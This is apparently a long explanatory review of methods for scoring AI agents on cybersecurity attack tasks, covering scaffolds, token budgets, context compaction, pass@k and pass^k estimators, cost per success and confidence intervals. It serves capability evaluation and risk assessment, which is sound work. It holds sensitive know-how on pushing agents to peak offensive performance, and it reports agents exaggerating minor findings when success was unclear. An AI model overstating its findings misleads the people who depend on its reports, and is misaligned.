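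Both conclusions go further than the data allow. Each score counts only first attempts, and Claude's best score for each of the three settings is the same 38, apparently from a single run at the defaults. If results varied as much as in the programming tests of Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs with the same setup on 50 tasks would typically differ by about three tasks. A lead of four to six tasks is therefore suggestive at most, and GPT-4.1's lead of one task is not evidence of a difference. GPT-4.1's drop from 20 solved tasks to 10 when the limit on each reply doubled to 8,192 tokens is harder to explain by chance. Shao and colleagues think longer replies may distract the model.

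The study also introduces *CTFJudge*, which uses another language model to compare the record of a run with an expert's solution and give reasons for each failure. The most common reason was a lack of security knowledge, followed by failure to turn a known weakness into a working attack and by too little exploration of the target. Poor division of work between the agents was rare. If these labels are right, further changes to the scaffold would have fixed only a minority of the failures, but the judge may attribute too many failures to missing knowledge because it sees an expert's solution.

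### Elicitation by competition

A single team may not think of the best setup. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites tests by Meta in which AI models scored 5% on one kind of memory error and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero team later reached 100% and 76% with a better scaffold. Petrov and Volkov, who also work at Palisade, therefore invited outside teams to enter their own agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025.

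The first had 20 challenges in cryptography and program analysis, all of which an agent could solve on its own computer. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of them, CAI, had taken about 500 hours to develop, and another had taken an individual participant 17 hours. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming agent, with a prompt for hacking challenges. ReAct&Plan, the Palisade agent that had scored 95% on InterCode-CTF three months earlier, solved 14 and tied for last. The agents did not all use the same model, so their scaffolds were not the only cause of the difference. The challenges were also too easy to show whether 500 hours of work had produced a better agent than 17 hours had.

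The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required the agent to connect to another machine. CAI solved 20 and finished in roughly the top tenth of more than 8,000 registered teams. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had matched CAI a week earlier, solved 5, and its other two agents solved 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software was not designed to connect to outside machines, which made most of the challenges unreachable regardless of the model's ability.

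Petrov and Volkov conclude that prizes are a cheap way to find out what models can do, since the first competition cost only $7,500 in prize money. The second competition supports this, because an outside team solved four times as many challenges as the best Palisade agent. But the method is fragile, because an evaluator can't assume that the strongest teams will take part. CAI's developers were the only outside team in the second competition, and none of the nine security start-ups that Palisade had invited to the first one accepted.

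### Do specialised scaffolds still help?

By 2026, general programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were strong enough that researchers asked in several studies whether special security software adds anything. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) point out that developers often introduce a new scaffold together with a newer model, then credit the scaffold with the whole improvement. They ran three general programming agents, all with GPT-5, twice each on the full set of 104 web hacking tasks from the security company XBOW.

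| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex was clearly ahead in both passes, so the scaffold still mattered with a much stronger model than GPT-4o. However, Codex also spent more than twice as much per pass. Two passes with OpenCode cost about $24 and solved 67 tasks at least once, while one pass with Codex cost about $28 and solved 70. All three agents had the same limit of $0.75 per task, but Codex used more of it. Equal limits therefore don't ensure equal spending, and much of a scaffold's apparent advantage may come from the agent working longer before it stops.

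Pi's results show how easily run-to-run variance can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Its score fell by 12 tasks between two passes with the same setup, a drop as large as its gap to Codex in the first pass. Dhakal and colleagues calculated that if Codex and Pi were equally good, a gap like that would arise by chance only 2.3% of the time. The same test on Pi's two passes gives about 3%.

Neither of two security-specific prompts improved Codex's score. A comparison with two published security systems showed that specialised scaffolds can still raise the score and may save money. But a plain agent, run repeatedly, solved as many tasks at least once as some of the specialised systems had reported solving, and newer models in the same plain scaffold did substantially better. A developer who claims that a security scaffold works should therefore show that it beats a plain agent with the same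 model and a similar budget.

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), who work mostly at Alias Robotics, compared five scaffolds on 33 of the Cybench challenges in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*. They ran every scaffold with the company's own mid-sized model, alias2-mini, because a top model would have solved most of the easier challenges in any scaffold. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 challenges. Mistral's agent and a minimal scaffold that a language model had repeatedly rewritten and tested on Cybench each solved 10. CAI, the specialised scaffold that had won the AI rankings at both Palisade competitions, solved only 7, but it stopped each run after $10 or 100 rounds, which may have held it back.

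The paper's figures give only modest support to its main claim that different scaffolds solve different challenges, so a combination works best. Four of the scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two of which only the minimal scaffold solved. The other 15 must be the same ones that Claude Code and Codex each solved, so combining these two would have raised the cost without solving any more. Codex cost $1,713 and Claude Code $5,122. However, the minimal scaffold solved its two extra challenges in under four minutes, while Claude Code and Codex ran out of time on them.

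The four scaffolds solved 19 challenges when they worked in parallel and shared their findings, and 17 without sharing. The difference of two could be chance. Using four scaffolds also means making four attempts, so four runs of Codex might have solved just as many for a similar total cost.

Specialised scaffolds may still matter more for weaker models. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for penetration-testing research, cites reports that minimal scaffolds work well with the best models. It also cites earlier work in which smaller models did better on networks of several machines when the scaffold gave them more structure. This fits the kinds of failure that Turtayev and colleagues fixed in 2024. Stronger models make fewer formatting errors and need less help with planning, but they still can't reach another machine unless the scaffold lets them.

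It is harder to establish whether the best scaffold depends on the model. Codex won with GPT-5, which comes from the same company, but only tied with Claude Code when both ran alias2-mini. These comparisons used different tasks, so they don't show that a company's models work best in its own scaffold. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) criticises EVMBench, an earlier benchmark that tests agents on flaws in blockchain programs, for usually running each model only in its own company's scaffold. The new study runs Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex in each of three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. This design can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, but it isn't always possible, because some of the other models could not run reliably in OpenCode.

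## How much does a larger budget change the score?

An agent with a good scaffold can still fail because its run ends too soon, and Claude Opus 4.6 often failed this way under Shi and colleagues' $10 cap. AISI found that scores on CTF tasks were still rising after 50 million tokens per run.

### What a cap does to a score

A *cumulative success curve* gives the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens. If κᵢ is the number of tokens that run i had used when it first succeeded, and N is the number of runs, then

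S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

A run that never succeeds counts in N but never in the top line.

Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. Four runs succeed, after 2, 4, 5 and 30 million tokens, and the other six fail. The success rate is 10% at 2 million tokens, 20% at 4 million and 30% at 5 million, then stays flat until it reaches 40% at 30 million. With a cap of 10 million, the evaluator would have reported 30% and counted the run that needed 30 million tokens as a failure.

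One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller cap, assuming the agent would have worked the same way under that cap. This assumption is reasonable when the agent doesn't know its budget, as in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, but an agent that knows its budget is running out may skip checks or guess.

Evaluators sometimes choose a low cap on purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the tasks can no longer measure their limits. But the cap also understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks, which take a human expert more than eight hours each, on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

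### How an agent continues after its memory fills up

Runs this long need compaction because some of the models tested can take in only about 200,000 tokens at once. McFadyen and colleagues had the scaffold summarise the run whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many systems compact well before the limit because models use information less reliably in very long text.

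A run of 50 million tokens contains far less than 50 million tokens of new text, because the model rereads its history every round and evaluators count it each time. McFadyen and colleagues equate 250 rounds on one programming benchmark with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per round. At that rate, 50 million tokens would last about 780 rounds.

A bad summary can ruin a run that was going well. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 office, programming and research tasks that agents had solved in all three runs before compaction. After compaction, accuracy averaged 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Chance probably explains part of the drop, since an agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row. But *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that success depends on the quality of the summary, based on a test that changed only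 the model writing the summaries.

A summary can present an agent's guess as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries and finds that most call for decisions and next steps as well as findings. After compaction, the agent can't tell which statements came from the environment and which were its own plans. An agent that only suspected a password was in a certain file might use millions of tokens looking for it there. If a score stops rising with a larger budget, the cause may be poor summaries rather than the limit of the model's ability.

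### Scores at 50 million tokens

In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular ran some of their private security tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so an agent might have solved some of these tasks with fewer tokens in another set of runs.

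The success rate AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, a score of 50% would require about 660 million tokens. This pattern can't hold for every budget, because it would put the score below zero at 1 million tokens and eventually above 100%.

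Single runs at these budgets were fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. An evaluation becomes expensive when it needs many runs. For example, five runs on each of 71 tasks, at $10 per run, would cost $3,550 for one model.

McFadyen and colleagues used AISI data of exactly that size for each of ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. The researchers counted a curve as rising if its slope over the last doubling, from 25 to 50 million tokens, was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. With 355 runs per model, two successes in that range were enough. A budget of 50 million tokens was therefore too small to measure everything these models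 could do, but the shortfall may have been small for some of them.

Newer models solved more tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. They estimate that, from the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks within reach grew by 49 percentage points and the success rate on those tasks grew by 22. Reach partly depends on reliability, because a model that solves a task 20% of the time has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs. Some of the growth in reach may therefore come from better reliability on tasks that older models could already solve occasionally.

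Across all their benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress mainly to reach and reliability, and less to efficiency, but on the security tasks efficiency also improved greatly. Their estimates imply that the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, it wrote about 40% as many. A low token cap therefore affects some models more than others, and a comparison between generations can change with the budget.

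### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, offers an explanation for the steady gain per doubling. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of AISI's own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

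Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long would need 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If a test has about equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour and four-hour tasks, each doubling of the budget brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

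Human time is only a rough guide to the budget a task needs. AISI puts the budget at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, but taken literally, these figures rise much faster than its own formula implies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview also solved tasks that take humans more than eight hours within 2.5 million tokens. The comparison leaves out every task that no agent solved, probably including some that need the most tokens.

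The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

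The 14-hour estimate is shaky. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours and only six took eight or more, so the estimate is longer than any task in the set unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI also wrote in May that time horizons were impossible to calculate without the lower cap. The evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for any particular length.

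### One long run or several short ones?

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one long run or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five other benchmarks but excluded the security tasks, which AISI had tested earlier under different conditions. It is therefore still unclear which approach is better for security tasks.

A curve of average success rates doesn't show whether one long attempt or many short ones would solve more tasks. With 50 million tokens, AISI's hypothetical model could make one attempt that succeeds 30% of the time, or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens that each succeed 5% of the time. If each short attempt has a 5% chance on every task, 25 of them would solve 72% of the tasks at least once. If the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, they would solve only 5%. An evaluator needs the results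 for each task to tell which case is closer. For The Last Ones, ten runs of 5 million tokens would almost certainly all fail, because no model has finished it with less than 30 million.

On programming benchmarks, splitting the token budget across several runs helped only when the budget was large. With 10 million tokens in total, ten short runs solved 72.0% of TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, while one long run solved 65.7%. The short runs overtook the long run between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten runs than with one.

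*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tests agents with up to 100 million tokens on non-security tasks, also finds that long runs eventually lose their advantage over a series of independent attempts. The agents kept improving their solutions past that point, but no faster than the independent attempts did. Together the two studies suggest that evaluators should give each run enough tokens to get through the task, then use the remaining tokens for new runs.

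McFadyen and colleagues also did not compare feedback conditions on the security tasks. In every security run, the agent received feedback on whether it had succeeded. On difficult academic questions, the gain from submitting more than one answer was 9.3 percentage points without this feedback and 25.2 with it. On TerminalBench the gain rose only from 8.4 to 12.4 points, and the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on final success. The effect may also be small for CTF tasks, where a flag is usually easy to recognise. A real attacker looking for one valuable document on a company's network gets no confirmation of having found it, so the curves may overstate how much that attacker would gain from a longer run.

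### What does one success cost?

A score that keeps rising doesn't tell an evaluator when to stop. Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. For the ten runs described earlier, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it would be:

| Cap, in tokens | Successes in 10 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $20 | $20.00 |
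| 5 million | 3 | $46 | $15.33 |
| 10 million | 3 | $81 | $27.00 |
| 50 million | 4 | $341 | $85.25 |

An evaluator who sets a very low cap pays for many runs that stop just before they would have succeeded, and one who sets a very high cap spends most of the money on runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks, with the cost per success falling and then rising as the cap increased. AISI recommends looking for the cap that minimizes this cost to avoid wasting tokens.

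The minimum is a good estimate of what an attack would cost someone who can choose when to give up, but a poor guide to the most a model can do. In the table, the cheapest cap is 5 million tokens, but the agent solves the task one additional time with 50 million. That extra success costs $295, which an attacker might be willing to pay to break into a bank.

The Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues show the same conflict. With a cap of $0.80 per run, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 89 of 117 runs, at $0.34 per success. With a cap of $2.10 it succeeded in 101 runs, at $0.48 per success, and the 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 each. An evaluator who preferred the cheaper cap would have reported 76% instead of 86%. (Kassianik and colleagues give costs three times as high, because they divide the cost of all three runs per challenge by the average number of challenges solved in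 one.)

To find the most a model can do, an evaluator would have to keep raising the budget until the model stopped solving new tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, and is also looking for ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones.

### When a larger budget helps little

Kassianik and colleagues argue that spending more helps much less in defensive investigations than in attacks. They used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored if every run costing more than $0.80 had failed.

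| Model | Cybench, $0.80 cap | Cybench, $2.10 cap | Investigation, $0.80 cap | Investigation, $2.10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

GPT-5.5's results contradict the general claim, since it gained more points on the investigation than on Cybench. Opus gained much less on the investigation than on Cybench, but it was already near the maximum there. The two kinds of task look fairly similar when gains are measured as a share of the points each model was still missing. With the larger budget, Opus gained 42% of its missing points on Cybench and 30% on the investigation, while GPT-5.5 gained a little under a third on both.

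DeepSeek is therefore the best evidence for a difference, since it gained ten points on Cybench and none on the investigation. Doubling its cap again to $4.20 raised its investigation score by only 0.9 points (95% interval −4.9 to +6.9). A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 8 of its 93 runs at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one, so some of the extra money may have gone unused. Kassianik and colleagues think that agents on defensive tasks often spend extra money on more searches after missing the important piece of evidence, while on offensive tasks the money gives them more chances to recover from a false start.

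A larger budget can also make little difference on offensive tasks. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in an application's own rules, such as a way for users to approve their own requests. Its main evaluation allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. A further experiment made 160 attempts on ten tasks with larger limits. Of these attempts, 21 were blocked, mostly because GPT-6 Astra refused. Only eight of the other 139 succeeded, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. Five of the eight successes stayed within the original limits, so trying again under those limits might have produced them too.

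Such flaws may be harder to find with a long search because the application often behaves normally while someone exploits them, so an agent may not get the clear sign of progress that a crash or a flag provides. AISI likewise reports that more compute helps most when agents can check their own work.

The scaffold also affects how much an agent gains from extra tokens. *MazeRunner* (2026) compares its developers' own penetration-testing agent, also called MazeRunner, with others. One of these, PentestGPT-V2, used about twice as many tokens as MazeRunner before it stopped making progress, yet it got less far into the targets. It wasted much of its budget repeating operations and getting stuck in loops, and it would probably have used extra tokens the same way.

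## Should the score reward one success or consistent success?

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten runs. An attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually, but a defender who runs the agent once will probably fail. Pass@k suits the attacker because it requires only one success in k runs, whereas pass^k requires all k runs to succeed.

### How to estimate both scores

If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For one task, therefore,

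pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator has to estimate both scores from m runs, of which c succeeded. The obvious method is to put c/m in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this makes pass@k too low on average. They proposed a different estimator:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula considers every possible group of k runs and gives the share of groups with at least one success. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k with a matching estimator, C(c, k) / C(m, k), which is the share of groups in which every run succeeded.

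With three successes in ten runs and k = 5, there are 252 groups of five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimator gives 1 − 21/252 = 0.917, while the simple formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

The simple formula is equivalent to drawing five runs from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failed run can then be drawn several times, which makes five failures look more likely than they are. The estimator never uses a run twice within a group, so each group consists of five independent attempts and has a probability of exactly (1 − p)^5 of containing only failures. The estimate is therefore correct on average.

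In a single case, the simple formula can still be closer to the true value. If p is exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, which is what the simple formula gave. But if the evaluator repeated the ten runs many times, the simple formula would average 0.760, because the agent wouldn't succeed in exactly three runs every time. It would average 0.689 with five runs per task and 0.803 with 25, so the same agent would seem to improve as the evaluator ran it more often. The estimator averages 0.832 in all three cases.

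The simple formula for pass^k gives estimates that are too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, mentions both the simple formula and the unbiased one. For a task with 10 successes in 20 runs, the simple formula gives a pass^5 of 3.1%, while the unbiased one gives 1.6%.

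An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise, so m should be larger than k. If they are equal, there is only one group of runs, and each task's estimate is either 0% or 100%. When p = 0.3 and k = 5, the standard deviation of a task's estimate is 37 percentage points with five runs and 21 with ten.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example in which k (8) is too close to m (10 runs). An agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 17%.

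The estimator also gives meaningless results if m counts something other than runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) constructs an example in which a single attempt at a programming task passes 4 of 10 automated tests. Entering those numbers as if they were runs gives a pass@5 of 98%, although the agent made one attempt and failed. An evaluator would make the same mistake by counting the completed steps of a cyber range as successful runs.

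### Why the average success rate is not enough

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. With a pass@1 of 10%, pass@10 is 65% if every task is equally hard for the agent, but only 10% if the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

Real results fall between these extremes. In Bjarnason and colleagues' programming tests, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, the same average would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Devstral-2, run in the same scaffold at temperature 0, averaged only one percentage point more, but its pass@5 was about 60%.

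The evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. For the four tasks in the first section, with 5, 3, 1 and 0 successes in five runs, the estimator gives pass@2 values of 100%, 90%, 40% and 0%, which average 57.5%. Putting the overall success rate of 45% into the simple formula gives 70%, which is too high because the formula treats the four tasks as equally hard.

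Examples in the literature often assume that every task is equally hard. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) warns that an agent may score 97% on pass@3 and only about 34% on pass^3. The paper attributes these figures to empirical testing, but they match what the formulas give for a 70% success probability on every task. The gap is smaller when tasks vary in difficulty. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in its better scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If the tasks had been equally hard, those scores would have been 99% and 10%.

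The choice of score can also decide whether a new model looks better than an old one. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on the 507 business tasks. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas. The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost disappeared at k = 20. But the trained model's pass^k was higher, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. A security evaluator who reported only pass@20 would have missed this improvement, which matters when an attacker has only one attempt.

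### Which score fits which user?

The right score depends on how many attempts someone gets and how serious a failure would be for them. The table is for a hypothetical agent with a 30% chance of succeeding on every task.

| Situation | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can make five unnoticed attempts and recognise success | pass@5 | 83% |
| An attacker gets one attempt | pass@1 | 30% |
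| A defender needs the agent to succeed five times in a row | pass^5 | 0.2% |
| A defender scans once for flaws | share missed, 1 − pass@1 | 70% |

Wiz Research and Irregular point out that attackers can often choose among many systems and need only occasional success. For such an attacker, pass@1 is informative even if every target blocks them after one failure. With an average success probability of 5%, an attacker who tries each of 1,000 systems once would break into about 50.

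For a defender, pass^k fits when an agent has to do the same job correctly every time, such as checking each new version of a program for one kind of flaw. An agent that succeeds in 95% of checks has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. If a program contains many different flaws, the share of flaws missed is more useful. A defender who combines several scans can use pass@k, like an attacker, but then has to sort through the false alarms from every scan.

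### What pass@k takes for granted

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists independent runs among the assumptions behind both scores. Runs are not independent if they share a condition that affects success. Suppose the provider's servers work on half of all days, and an agent always succeeds on those days and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. If runs were independent, that would imply a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, but for five runs on the same day, both are 50%. Erdem's overloaded servers and leftover files are milder cases of the same problem.

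The attacker must also recognise success. The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each and automated tests to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the tests were replaced by choosing the attempt the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%.

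A check that sometimes accepts wrong results limits what repetition can achieve. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if a check accepts a correct result with probability T and a wrong one with probability F, the share of accepted results that are correct is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If an agent finds a working attack in 10% of runs, and the check accepts every working attack and 5% of failed runs, only 69% of accepted results are working attacks. For a harder task with a 1% success probability, the share falls to 17%. Running more attempts doesn't change these shares.

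*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit on short programming problems. Solutions accepted from weaker models were wrong more often, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they made. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

This limit matters little for CTF tasks, where the flag proves success. Checks are less reliable in open-ended searches, although Wei and colleagues treat security tasks in general as having perfect checks. Wiz Research and Irregular found that without a clear sign of success, their agents reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. An attacker who immediately tries to use a supposed break-in will discover most such errors, but a defender reading a list of reported flaws may not.

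The pass@k formula also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, and each failure carries a 20% chance that the defender blocks it permanently. The agent's chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or 21%. The formula would give 92% after 50 attempts and close to 100% after 100.

Finally, pass@k assumes that nobody learns between attempts. After a first failure, a defender may repair the flaw, and an attacker may change approach. In one real investigation, Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent three web directories from an initial search. The agent made about 500 tool calls on those directories in an hour and found nothing. A human then searched more widely and within about five minutes found an exposed administration page with a default password. Fresh runs from the same starting information would probably have failed too, so pass@k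 would have been low. But an attacker who widened the search after the first failure might have succeeded quickly.

### Does pass@k exaggerate what an agent can do?

Supporters of pass@k argue that a risk assessment should estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. If an agent breaks into a system once in ten attempts at $2 each, the attack is clearly possible and costs about $20. A pass@1 of 10% would make the same agent look unreliable and perhaps harmless.

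With enough attempts, an agent can solve a task that it almost always fails. If it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, its pass@1,000 is 63%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examines 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and reports that, for many of the problems, correct answers existed but were rare. A high pass@k is therefore hard to interpret without k and the cost per success. It also isn't an upper limit on the model's ability, because a better scaffold can raise it. Milletarì and Kundu caution that it neither predicts nor limits what further training could achieve.

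Critics object that pass@k overstates practical ability because benchmarks are easier than real attacks. Most benchmarks name one target and confirm success with a flag. When Wiz Research and Irregular told their agents to look for flaws across the whole domain that hosted their ten challenges, the agents no longer found all nine flags they had captured before, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A success still cost only $1 to $10, so such attacks remained affordable even though the less realistic test had overstated the agents' efficiency.

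The argument for pass@k is strongest when attackers can copy the target and test their results in private, as they can with published software. For a monitored company network, where defenders may notice each failure, pass@1 is usually the better starting point.

### Which scores can be compared?

An agent with a 30% success probability on every task scores 30% on pass@1 but 97% on pass@10. A weak agent with ten attempts can outscore a much stronger one with a single attempt. Wei and colleagues list earlier security evaluations with values of k from 3 to 30, so their headline percentages are not comparable. Readers can't convert between them either, because the conversion depends on how success probabilities vary between tasks.

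The best settings can also change with k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Measuring pass@100 at the best temperature for pass@1 would understate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

Comparing one agent's best results with another's average is just as misleading. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, OpenCode solved 67 tasks at least once, which looks almost equal to Codex's average of 70 per pass. When both agents are scored the same way, Codex leads by 81 to 67 on tasks solved at least once and by 70 to 55.5 on the average per pass.

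Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of runs and successes for every task. Readers can then estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. For larger k, they would have to make assumptions about successes nobody has observed. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run fails all ten runs about 60% of the time, which gives an estimated pass@10 of zero when the true value is about 40%.

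## How uncertain is a score from a small set of tasks?

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a later *checkpoint*, or version, of the same model. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference.

### Ten runs of one cyber range

A *95% confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the true success rate, calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. An exact method gives intervals of 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

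Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the two versions were equally good, those nine successes would split between the two groups of ten runs at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. This probability, 0.37, is the *p-value* from *Fisher's exact test*. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't show that the versions are equally good. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends calculating the probability that one model is better. If we assume before the test that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each version, the results give a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher rate. Fisher's test in this case amounts to starting from the much more extreme assumption that the older version almost always succeeds and the newer one almost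 never does, which still gives a probability of 82%.

The newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the older version never finished it. If the older version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI is therefore probably right that the newer version is stronger, but the results from The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for it.

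The results are even weaker evidence of how other models rank. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so its interval is also 7% to 65%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions critics who consider GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs, but an agent with a 20% success rate would fail all ten about 11% of the time. The average number of completed steps uses more of the data than the number of finished runs, and by that measure the older Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus.

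AISI shows the spread of those averages with a band from the worst run to the best. Such a band tends to widen as the number of runs grows, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty. For three of the models in the April chart, the line averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so the band could narrow there simply because there are fewer runs.

All these intervals describe success on one range. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval would shrink to about 27% to 33%, but we would still learn almost nothing from it about other networks. In a long chain of steps, a single obstacle can keep the success rate at zero. The older Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its runs didn't test what it could do against industrial equipment.

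### Which interval should an evaluator use?

The most common interval for a success rate uses the *normal approximation*:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

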